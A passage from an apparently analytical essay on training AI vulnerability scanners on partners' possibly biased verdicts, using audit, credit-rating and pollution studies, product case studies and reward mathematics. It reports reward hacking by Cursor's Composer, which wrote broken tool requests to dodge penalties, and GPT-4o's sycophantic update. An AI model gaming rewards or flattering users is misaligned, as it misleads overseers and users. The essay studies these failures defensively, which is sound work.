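These figures give a rough estimate of something like the wrongful-dispute rate, the share of real violations that auditors reported as compliant. Under the old system, 44.3% of repeat readings broke the standard, so an excess of 28.8 points means auditors passed about 65% of violations. The same calculation gives about 14% under the new system. Both estimates would be too low if auditors also failed some readings that met the standard, and too high if plants ran their filters for the audit, which they knew about in advance, but not for the unannounced check.

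In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Readings by the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the new system having attracted more honest firms, which suggests that a developer can't solve the problem just by choosing partners with good reputations. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the repeat readings, finds a gap in the same direction but uses much less data. If the new system had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in the stricter comparison about one time in eight.

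The sample also has two weaknesses. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and adjusting for the kinds of plants that didn't file reduces the 23.4-point effect to 19.0. The repeat readings under the old system came disproportionately from plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the 28.8-point figure may not hold for the whole market. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the main result.

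### What a developer could copy

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Some would probably fail alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors can still get work by being lenient. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on the separate parts. When pay for accuracy began in 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) True pollution at those plants was probably falling, so the jump suggests that auditors became more truthful. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if they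 had recently had a reading checked there. But the start date of pay for accuracy wasn't chosen at random, so another change at the start of 2010 could have contributed to the jump.

The checks and the pay for accuracy would be the easiest parts for an AI developer to copy. It could have an independent reviewer check a random sample of a partner's verdicts and reward the partner for agreement. Random assignment of reviewers would be much harder, because a developer can't order a customer to show private code to a stranger the way a regulator can order a plant to admit an auditor. The stranger would also lack knowledge that a good verdict may need, such as who can reach the router's administration page. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well checks and rewards would work if the partner still judged its own product.

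The repeat readings also benefited from universal agreement on what the instruments should measure, which security reviews often lack. Rerunning an attack can often settle whether a fault exists, but not whether it counts as a vulnerability, which was the main dispute at curl.

The motives also differ. An auditor who passed a dirty plant gained repeat business, and the plant avoided a penalty. A deployment partner gives its verdict to a developer that can't fine the partner, and the partner usually wants to know about flaws in its product. Partners therefore probably have less reason to misreport most findings, so the 65% is not a forecast of w for them.

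### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network whose affiliates ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings that met the standard rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

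The regulator's penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Honest reports apparently changed what plants did where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty. Honest verdicts on AI findings might similarly improve the training data without leading partners to repair many more flaws.

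Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that prevents both auditors and officials from influencing who audits a plant. India's national audit rules of 2025 also select auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Random assignment is evidently practical for a government, but these reforms don't replicate the trial. J-PAL's account includes no measurement of audit accuracy after the statewide change. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

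### Bond ratings after the issuer began to pay

A bond rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. It uses Moody's as a benchmark because, if the economy had made bonds safer after 1974, both agencies' ratings should have risen.

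S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before its switch, then rose until the two no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its credit was weaker and it had more to gain from a better rating.

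A partner could likewise judge most findings fairly but misjudge those that would delay a release or alarm a large customer. Its average wrongful-dispute rate would then look harmless to anyone checking its verdicts, but a model trained on them would learn to avoid the most consequential findings.

Unlike the Gujarat trial, the bond study has no independent measure of the truth, so the higher ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps a company that pays for its rating also tells the agency more about its business. That would resemble a partner who rejects a finding because it has information the scanner lacks. But payment could also make the agency somewhat more lenient, and the accuracy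 result doesn't rule that out.

*Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined Moody's ratings from 2001 to 2010, when two large shareholders together owned about 23.5% of the company. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which those shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and duration of the investment, and could not be explained by Moody's ratings being more informative. The investments were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that a reviewer's interests can affect its judgements even when the fee-payer stays the same.

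S&P is also more like the AI developer than the partner. It sells ratings to the companies it rates, just as a developer sells scans to the companies whose code it scans. The bond study therefore gives some reason to worry that developers will make their tools more lenient to please customers. Training on customers' verdicts could make the tools more lenient even if nobody at the developer intended it.

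Reviewers may still be biased when someone other than the party under review pays them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings can favor the interests of the investors who pay for them, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. Reviewers paid by an AI developer could likewise favor confirming its model's findings, but they don't always do so. The outside firms that Anthropic engaged lowered many of Claude's severity ratings.

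### When the organisation under review reports on itself

A deployment partner judges its own product, unlike the auditors in Gujarat and the analysts at S&P, who were outsiders. A randomised experiment in Norway comes closer to the partner's position. In 2007 the country's environmental agency began to check about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia, because some of these goods contained hazardous substances. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 534 checks from the first three rounds. The agency chose at random which firms an official would visit and which would receive a form to complete themselves. Officials filled in the same form on their visits, and agency staff then decided from each completed form whether the firm had broken a rule.

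They found violations at 54% of the firms that officials visited but at only 30% of those that reported on themselves. Because the agency assigned the two kinds of check at random, the true rates should have been about the same. Self-reporting therefore missed at least 44% of the firms with violations, and more if the visits missed some too. (Telle writes that self-audits caught 80% fewer firms, but the figures mean that visits caught 80% more.)

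The experiment doesn't show how much of this was deliberate. Telle points out that some firms may not have known the rules and that the two kinds of check may reveal different violations. A visit also replaced an interested person with a neutral one who was probably more expert. With software, the partner may be the more expert one, because it often knows its product better than an outside reviewer does.

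Norwegian firms also had to report their own violations, while a partner receives a specific claim, often with a demonstration of the attack. Leaving something off a form is probably easier than denying a documented flaw, so the Norwegian result is a better guide to what companies would disclose without a scanner than to how often they would reject a scanner's findings.

In the same experiment, before the checks began, the agency sent some randomly chosen firms a letter announcing that it would audit more often. It later found violations at 41% of the firms that got the letter and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Telle suggests that firms may have expected only a warning for a first offence. The letter was meant to make firms obey the rules rather than report honestly, so the experiment didn't directly test whether announcing checks makes verdicts more honest.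 Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that announcing spot checks will change much if a partner loses nothing when a check goes against it.

In a larger example, China's central government relied on city officials to report air pollution for which they were responsible, until it began to automate the monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the date of each switch, in 654 separate comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Automating the monitors would not have made the air dirtier, so the jump suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

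Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result from the original data, and it held up when they changed the adjustments for weather. They also checked a separate measure of airborne particles that didn't come from local officials, and found no jump in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it. This strongly suggests that the reporting changed rather than the air. However, automation may also have corrected honest measurement errors, so manipulation may not account for the whole 35%.

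A program that reruns an attack could do for some AI findings what the automatic monitors did for air pollution, because a partner couldn't easily deny a flaw the program had just reproduced.

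## How user verdicts already change deployed AI tools

Several developers of AI tools already use customers' reactions to change what the tools report. Some tools save a reaction as a rule or in a document that the model reads, and it affects only the customer who gave it. Others use reactions as part of a reward to train weights that all customers share. In their public accounts, which are mostly short product announcements, the developers rarely consider that a customer might have a reason to give a wrong verdict.

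### Bugbot's learned rules

Cursor, which makes a code editor, also offers Bugbot, an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests, the proposed code changes that a team reviews before merging. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao describes three signals that Cursor takes from merged pull requests. Developers can react to a comment, using a downvote if they didn't find it useful. They can also reply to explain what was wrong with it. Human reviewers can add comments about problems that Bugbot missed.

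Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules, which are extra written instructions, and evaluates them against incoming pull requests. If a candidate gets enough support from the signals, Bugbot activates it and it begins to influence reviews. Bugbot can disable an active rule that draws consistently negative signals, and customers can edit or delete rules. When Cursor announced the feature, more than 110,000 repositories had switched it on and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. If each rule belongs to one repository, no more than about 40% of those repositories had a rule.

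Suppose the router firm's engineer replies to a comment about the password bypass that only staff can reach the page, and Bugbot forms a rule to ignore login problems there. The process for disabling bad rules would probably work poorly here. People can downvote the comments that result when a rule makes Bugbot report too much, but a rule that suppresses findings leaves no comments to downvote, so the mistake is caught only if a human reviewer notices the flaw that Bugbot didn't report. Rules based on wrongful disputes may therefore last longer than rules based on wrongful confirmations. Cursor gives no figures for how many rules suppress findings or how many it has disabled, so this is only an inference from how the feature works.

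Learned rules customise Bugbot for particular repositories, but an older feedback loop affects what Bugbot reports to every customer. Cursor's staff would change Bugbot, test whether developers resolved a larger share of its comments (the resolution rate), and ship the change if they did. Zhao writes that all of Bugbot's earlier improvements came about this way.

### Is an unresolved comment a false alarm?

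When Bugbot left its trial phase in July 2025, developers resolved 52% of the bugs it reported before merging the code, which Zhao describes as "indicating the rest were false positives". The resolution rate was later 78.13% across 50,310 pull requests in public repositories. Cursor used an AI model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment.

Developers' own explanations suggest that many unresolved comments are not false alarms. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The researchers then sampled 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted, and sorted the answers by reason:

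| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggested code was wrong or would break something | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The developer claimed to have fixed it, but no fix was found | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another design or style | 10.2% |

Most of the remaining developers postponed the work. At least 35% of the answers came from developers who accepted that there was a problem, since they fixed it another way or claimed to have fixed it. Even the 28.7% aren't all false alarms, because a comment can identify a real flaw but propose a broken repair, as happened with some of the patches for radare2.

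These percentages don't translate directly into an error rate for Cursor's reading. Cursor's measure would probably count many of the alternative fixes as resolved, because it is based on whether the developer addressed the comment rather than whether they used the suggested code. The sample also leaves out comments that nobody answered. At least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the AI's first comment, and nobody knows why developers ignored those comments.

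Silence was even more common with older tools. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied four AI reviewers in detail and found that developers had addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of the reviewers' comments, depending on the tool. For each tool, more than half of the comments were specific enough to act on but led to no change. The study didn't check whether those comments were correct.

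A better test uses judges who know neither the developer's response nor the tool's score. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that ranks AI reviewers by whether developers act on their suggestions. To check this signal, experts assessed 150 comments from 11 tools and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. For ten of the 11 tools, the share of comments that experts judged real was larger than the share that developers had acted on. The experts assessed only 6 to 32 comments per tool, so the individual gaps mean little, but the pattern suggests that developers don't act on a fair number of real problems.

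A resolved comment can also be a false alarm, since a developer may make a pointless change when arguing would take longer. Training would then reward the model for it.

All this makes a rising resolution rate hard to interpret. Suppose a tool reports 100 problems and developers fix 52. If it stops reporting 33 of the 48 they left alone, its rate rises from 52% to 78%, even if all 33 were real. Cursor reports that Bugbot was finding more bugs as its rate rose, so reporting less doesn't explain the improvement. But the mix of bugs could have shifted toward the kinds developers readily fix.

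### Changed severities and dismissed alerts

Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding vulnerabilities, also uses feedback to change later scans. According to OpenAI's announcement, when a user changes a finding's criticality rating, the tool can use that change to refine the project's threat model. As in Claude Security, the threat model is an editable text that the tool reads before it scans, according to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, so the feedback affects only that repository.

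With Codex Security, a user can alter the threat model without opening it. If the router engineer lowers the severity of the password bypass from critical to low, the revised threat model might describe the whole office network as trusted. The engineer could correct this, but only after noticing the change.

OpenAI reports that during Codex Security's trial phase, the rate of false positives fell by more than 50% across all repositories and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. OpenAI doesn't say who decided that a finding was false or exaggerated. If customers decided, the figures reflect both better detection and closer agreement with customers. Codex Security tests some findings in an isolated environment, so better detection is a plausible part of the explanation.

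GitHub, the code-hosting service, runs a code scanner that uses queries, which are search patterns for particular kinds of flaws. After someone dismisses an alert, the same code won't raise it again. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* also advises users to choose the reason for a dismissal carefully, because it "may affect whether a query continues to be included in future analysis". GitHub doesn't specify whether this means analysis of the same project or of all projects. If it means all projects, one project's dismissals could help retire a query that others need.

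Users can also dismiss many alerts at once, such as every alert for one type of weakness. This is convenient when a query raises many false alerts in a project. But if GitHub counts each dismissal separately, a hurried user who dismisses 300 alerts would have 300 times the influence of someone who carefully examined one.

### An AI judge tuned to a company's past verdicts

Companies also use past verdicts to build tools that judge new reports. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 reports through its bug bounty programme in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. To cope, it built an AI agent that assesses each report before a person makes the final decision. Elastic reports in *Agents vs. agents* that the agent agreed with the company's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports.

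Elastic first compared the agent's recommendations with the engineers' decisions on a sample of 300 reports, then wrote new rules to address the disagreements. Over five rounds, agreement on the sample rose from 75% to 84%. Precision, the share of reports the agent accepted that the engineers had also accepted, rose from 52% to 68%. Elastic then tested the agent on its full history of more than 3,300 reports and found further errors, such as too much scepticism about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser.

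The 85% agreement means less if the engineers reject most reports. Elastic doesn't give their rejection rate, but the agent rejects roughly 70% of reports in its first stage. If the engineers reject a similar share, a program that rejected everything would agree with them about 70% of the time. Elastic also doesn't say whether it kept the 764 reports separate from those it used to write the rules, though it acknowledges that performance on new reports is what matters.

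Agreement can also differ from accuracy, because the agent is judged against the company's own record. The change that helped most was giving the agent the historical acceptance rate for each category of flaw. The agent now requires stronger evidence in categories that Elastic has rarely accepted. This is sensible if the past rejections were right, and many probably were, since Elastic's products make some network requests by design that outsiders mistake for flaws. But if a company had wrongly rejected a category for years, the same method would make its agent less likely to accept a true report in that category.

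Elastic doesn't yet feed new outcomes back into the rules, partly to prevent outsiders from gradually shifting them with misleading reports, but it plans to. A category's low acceptance rate could then lead to more rejections, which would lower the rate further. This risk is limited because a person still decides every case and the agent can try to reproduce an attack, which provides some evidence that doesn't depend on earlier verdicts.

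Splunk, another software company, takes a similar approach. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu recommends teaching an AI judge the product's known false positives and the company's expectations about severity. At both companies, the effects are internal, except that outside researchers who submit reports have to accept them.

### When reactions become rewards

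Cursor has gone further with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on whether users accept its suggestions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

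0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

For code suggestions this is a clear improvement, because a user who rejects an edit loses little. The same rewards could do harm in a vulnerability scanner. Suppose partners confirm only 20% of the real flaws that require an attacker inside the office. The average reward for reporting one would be −0.05, so training would teach the model not to report these flaws even when the evidence is conclusive. If the retrained scanner then went to every partner, as Cursor's retrained model goes to its users generally, even partners who wanted to hear about these flaws would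 not be told.

Rewarding acceptance can also produce too many trivial suggestions. GitHub optimised the original version of Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to measure how much of the suggested text users kept. A scanner's developer could have the same problem if partners readily confirm small flaws that are easy to fix.

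Cursor also trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release new weights as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model wrote a broken request to use a tool, such as a command for reading a file. The model began to write broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by giving broken requests a negative reward. Part of the reward also depended on the edits the model made, and the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's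 staff noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Both cases matter for a developer that trains only on findings with a recorded verdict. A model might learn to describe a flaw that partners often dispute as a vague question or a general remark, which would get no verdict and so no penalty. The report would look more cautious, but the partner would be less likely to notice the flaw. Cursor caught its problem because the rate of edits, an obvious number, was falling. A decline in findings about one rare category of vulnerability would be much harder to see.

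### Using reactions to set priorities

Cognition, another maker of coding tools, used people's reactions to decide what to reward in training, but not which bugs were real. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe a model that looks for bugs in new code. During training, they compared its reports with bugs that developers later fixed and traced back to that code.

Early versions of the model flagged many harmless changes, and the employees who tried them complained. In response, the developers lowered a parameter, β, from 1 to 0.5. This parameter sets the balance between precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports. The final reward still gave recall twice the weight of precision, but with the same formula and starting point, a β of 1 would have given recall eight times the weight of precision.

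They also measured how long employees waited before switching away from the tool, and used those times to penalise slow answers in a second phase of training. When they trained for speed and accuracy together from the start, the model tended to become very fast but miss real bugs.

This division of labour offers some protection against wrongful disputes. A user who dislikes a true finding can make the next model report somewhat fewer findings or work somewhat faster, but can't turn that finding into an example of a mistake. The protection is incomplete because a preference for fewer reports still leaves some real findings unreported. The list of known bugs also omits any flaw that nobody fixed.

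### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

The best-known case of user ratings changing a widely used model in unwanted ways involved no conflict of interest. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

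The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, according to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

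*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's standard tests before the release missed the problem. Some human testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in a trial preferred the new version, and the company released it. The trial had the same weakness as the reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time.

The users presumably gave honest ratings, but a pleasing answer and a good answer often look alike to the reader. Partners' verdicts could similarly come to reflect whether a finding was welcome rather than whether it was real. A developer that tested the next scanner by asking partners whether they preferred it would be likely to miss the change. The episode doesn't show how large that effect would be, since OpenAI changed more than one thing in the update, and a security team can check a finding while a chatbot user often can't check praise.

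### Verdicts taken from bounty programmes

Some organisations may already be training AI on bounty verdicts without permission. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, reported in March 2026 that its queue of submissions had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It gave several causes, including beginners using AI without checking the results. It also linked a number of accounts to security organisations that "appear to be" using its verdicts as training data. Bugcrowd said these organisations repeatedly submitted reports with little detail from multiple fake accounts and used the outcomes as rewards in reinforcement learning.

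Bugcrowd names no organisation and publishes no evidence of the training itself, so its claim remains an informed suspicion. The company can see patterns in who submits reports, but not what happens to the verdicts afterwards. It considered the problem serious enough to repeat the claim in a later post, where it announced identity checks for paid programmes and limits on how many reports poorly performing accounts can have under review.

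If the suspicion is right, this would be a real example of training on verdicts from parties with an interest in the outcome. In many of these programmes, the companies that pay for valid reports also pay Bugcrowd, whose reviewers judge the reports. Even without that interest, the verdicts would be poor labels, because a reviewer may reject a thin report for lack of evidence even if the flaw is real, and a model could learn to write more convincing reports without finding more flaws.

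### Where a partner's verdicts may end up

A company that uses one of these products openly may not know how widely its verdicts are used either. Zhao doesn't say whether downvotes and replies to Bugbot also train a model that other customers use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that users' responses change Composer's shared weights, but not which customers' responses they include or whether a company can opt out. OpenAI explains how feedback on Codex Security affects later scans of the same project, but doesn't say whether it could also help train a future model.

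Whether a particular partner's verdicts can be used for training depends on its contract and the developer's data-use terms. A promise not to train on a customer's code doesn't obviously cover the customer's verdicts, yet a written reason for a dismissal may reveal how a private system works. The announcements don't disclose how many verdicts come from each customer or how many anyone has checked, so an outsider can't tell whether one large partner could noticeably shift a shared model.

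This uncertainty could affect the verdicts. A partner that expects its answer to affect only its own dashboard has less reason to be careful than one that knows it is helping train everybody's scanner. But a partner that worries about secrecy may give less detail once it learns about the training.

### Developers' actions as evidence

One response to unreliable verdicts is to ignore what people say about a finding and look at what they do. CodeReviewBench takes this approach. Every day it collects public pull requests that AI reviewers have commented on, and an AI model judges whether developers later changed the code to address each suggestion. It has judged more than 500,000 pull requests. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues' main argument is that developers' actions are hard to game, because anyone trying to manipulate the scores would have to change how thousands of independent developers behave.

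The researchers have reasonable evidence that the signal measures something useful. Experts who also matched suggestions to code changes agreed with the AI judge in 85.6% of the cases where they reached a definite answer. The benchmark ranks 11 tools by precision, the share of suggestions that developers acted on. This ranking resembled one based on issues that experts had listed in 50 pull requests. The correlation was 0.69, but with only 11 tools, anything from 0.12 to 0.94 is plausible. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

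They also tested whether a model could learn from these actions by training a small open model to prefer suggestions that developers had acted on over ones they had ignored. They trained a second copy with the labels swapped. The copy with the correct labels scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher on a combined measure of precision and recall, but the test used only 60 pull requests and one training run per version, so the margins of error overlap. They also scored the models against developers' later actions, so a model could do well by predicting what developers would fix, even if it missed other problems in the code.

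The argument about gaming concerns companies that sell AI reviewers and want a better ranking. The developers in the data generally have no stake in how a tool scores. A deployment partner does have a stake in the tool's findings, and it can affect the signal by taking the easiest option, leaving its own flaw unrepaired, without having to influence thousands of strangers.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues warn that "pure precision rewards silence", so CodeReviewBench combines precision with recall. This doesn't prevent the problem here, because recall is measured as the share of developer-fixed issues that the tool had reported, so a flaw that nobody fixes can't count as missed.

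Suppose a scanner reports ten real flaws, and the partner fixes the six that are easy to fix and ignores the four that are hard to fix. The partner also fixes two flaws that the scanner missed. On the benchmark, precision is 6/10, recall is 6/8, and the combined score, their harmonic mean, is 67%. If the scanner stops reporting the four hard flaws, it becomes less useful, but its precision rises to 6/6, its recall stays at 6/8, and its score rises to 86%.

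The benchmark's filters don't solve this either. More than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the AI's review, and the researchers exclude these because nobody might have looked at the review. A partner that fixes the six flaws that are easy to fix has clearly looked, so its data would stay in, and the four flaws it left unfixed would count against the scanner. Limits on how much any one author and repository can contribute help with a public ranking of thousands of projects, but they would help less if a developer had only a few large partners.

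Timing is another difference. A developer usually deals with a comment on new code before merging it, so the absence of a change is soon informative. If a flaw in a product already on sale hasn't been repaired, that may only mean nobody has got to it yet, as may be the case for the unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.

Repairs are still valuable evidence that a finding was real, because they take the partner time or money, but inaction is much weaker evidence that it was false. A developer could therefore reward findings that lead to repairs and leave the rest out of training. The model could then report any number of false alarms without penalty, as with Composer's discarded tool requests. To discourage false alarms without also discouraging reports of real flaws that are expensive to repair, someone other than the partner has to check whether the unrepaired findings are real, at least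 for a sample.

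## The mathematics of learning from wrongful disputes

Verdicts can contain many errors and still teach a model to prefer real findings to false alarms, as long as the errors are random. Two rates describe such errors: the wrongful-dispute rate, w, and the wrongful-confirmation rate, v, which is the share of false alarms that the partner calls real. If a confirmed finding earns 1 and a disputed one earns 0, a real finding earns 1 − w on average and a false alarm earns v. The gap between these averages is

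J = 1 − w − v,

which statisticians call Youden's index. If w = 0.4 and v = 0.1, a real finding earns 0.6 on average, a false alarm earns 0.1, and J is 0.5.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Training makes a report more probable if its reward is above average. If a false alarm earns v on average, a real finding earns v + J, and a share q of the model's reports is real, then the average reward is v + Jq. A real finding exceeds this average by J(1 − q), and a false alarm falls short of it by Jq. With perfect verdicts, these gaps would be 1 − q and q. Random errors multiply both gaps by J, so while J is positive, training still favors real findings, but more weakly. When J is 0, real findings and false alarms earn the same and the model learns nothing. When J is negative, false alarms earn more, and training makes the model worse.

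Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed these effects in *Rate or Fate?* for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that compares the rewards from a model's several attempts at the same task. They concluded that if J is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. At J = 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

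*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a model trained on such rewards ends up less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains why the two results are compatible. The more optimistic result assumes training without the penalty that developers often add to stop a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Errors in the verdicts weaken the learning signal but leave the penalty at full strength, so training settles closer to the starting model. More computing power may not help much in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted when the researchers used substantially more compute.

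In Rad and colleagues' analysis, wrongful disputes are especially harmful late in training. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If the partner never disputes a real finding, the spread almost vanishes once nearly all of the model's reports are real, and dividing by it magnifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes. Wrongful disputes keep the spread large, so the signal stays weak. The model's error rate then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. Halving the error rate therefore requires doubling the total number of steps, instead of multiplying it by about 1.4.

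### Correcting for known error rates

A developer that knows w and v can remove the distortion from the average reward. Write r for the reward from the verdict, 1 or 0. A false alarm earns v on average and a real finding earns v + J, so subtracting v and dividing by J gives a corrected reward,

(r − v)/J,

that averages 0 for false alarms and 1 for real findings. In the example with w = 0.4 and v = 0.1, a confirmation now earns 1.8 and a dispute earns −0.2. A real finding averages 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1, and a false alarm averages 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.

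*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) proved a general version of this result for programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models trained on an unreliable checker's judgements.

The correction can't recover information lost to the partner's errors, and it makes individual rewards noisier. Before the correction, the reward for a real finding has a variance of w(1 − w), or 0.24 in the example. Dividing the reward by J divides the variance by J², which raises it to 0.96. At J = 0.2, the correction multiplies the variance by 25, and the developer would need 25 times as many verdicts to average out the extra noise.

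It also leaves the ranking of findings unchanged, since it shifts and stretches all rewards in the same way. In ordinary GRPO it has no effect, because dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels it, so El Mansouri and colleagues had to change that divisor too. The size of the rewards matters when training weighs them against something that doesn't shrink with J, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a vulnerability scanner, it also matters because the model can report nothing.

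### When the model can stay silent

The following model is an invented illustration, not a published result. A scanner notices a possible flaw and can either report it or stay silent. A confirmed report earns 1, a disputed report costs c, and silence earns 0. The partner never confirms a false alarm, so v = 0. If p is the scanner's belief that the flaw is real, the chance that the partner confirms the report is p(1 − w), and the average reward for reporting is

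p(1 − w) − c[1 − p(1 − w)] = (1 + c)(1 − w)p − c.

This is greater than the 0 for silence only if

p > c / ((1 + c)(1 − w)).

If a dispute costs as much as a confirmation earns, then c = 1 and the threshold is 0.5/(1 − w):

| Wrongful-dispute rate, w | Belief needed before reporting pays | Average reward for a finding that is certainly real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
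| 0.5 | reporting never pays | 0 |
| 0.6 | reporting never pays | −0.2 |

With an honest and accurate partner, the scanner should report any flaw that is more likely real than not. If the partner disputes 40% of real findings, a scanner trained on its verdicts learns to hold back a flaw to which it assigns an 80% probability of being real. When the partner disputes at least half of real findings (w ≥ 0.5), reporting even a certain flaw earns no more reward than staying silent.

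Training makes the scanner more likely to stay silent wherever similar reports have earned less than 0 on average, whether or not it does this calculation or represents a belief as a number.

Natarajan and colleagues derived the same threshold in a different setting. They studied the classifier whose predictions most often match labels that contain random errors. If the only errors are real examples labelled as false, that classifier predicts "real" only when an example's true chance of being real exceeds 0.5/(1 − w). The scanner likewise becomes very good at predicting which findings the partner will confirm, and when w is high, it predicts that the partner will confirm none.

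The smaller the penalty for a disputed finding, the more disputes it takes before a scanner does better by not reporting. That threshold is w = 1/(1 + c), where w is the share of real findings that partners dispute and c is the penalty for a disputed finding divided by the reward for an accepted one. In Cursor's rewards for its Tab model, the penalty for a rejection is a third of the reward for an acceptance, so c = 1/3. A scanner trained with those rewards would stop reporting once partners disputed 75% of real findings.

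### A positive J does not protect real findings

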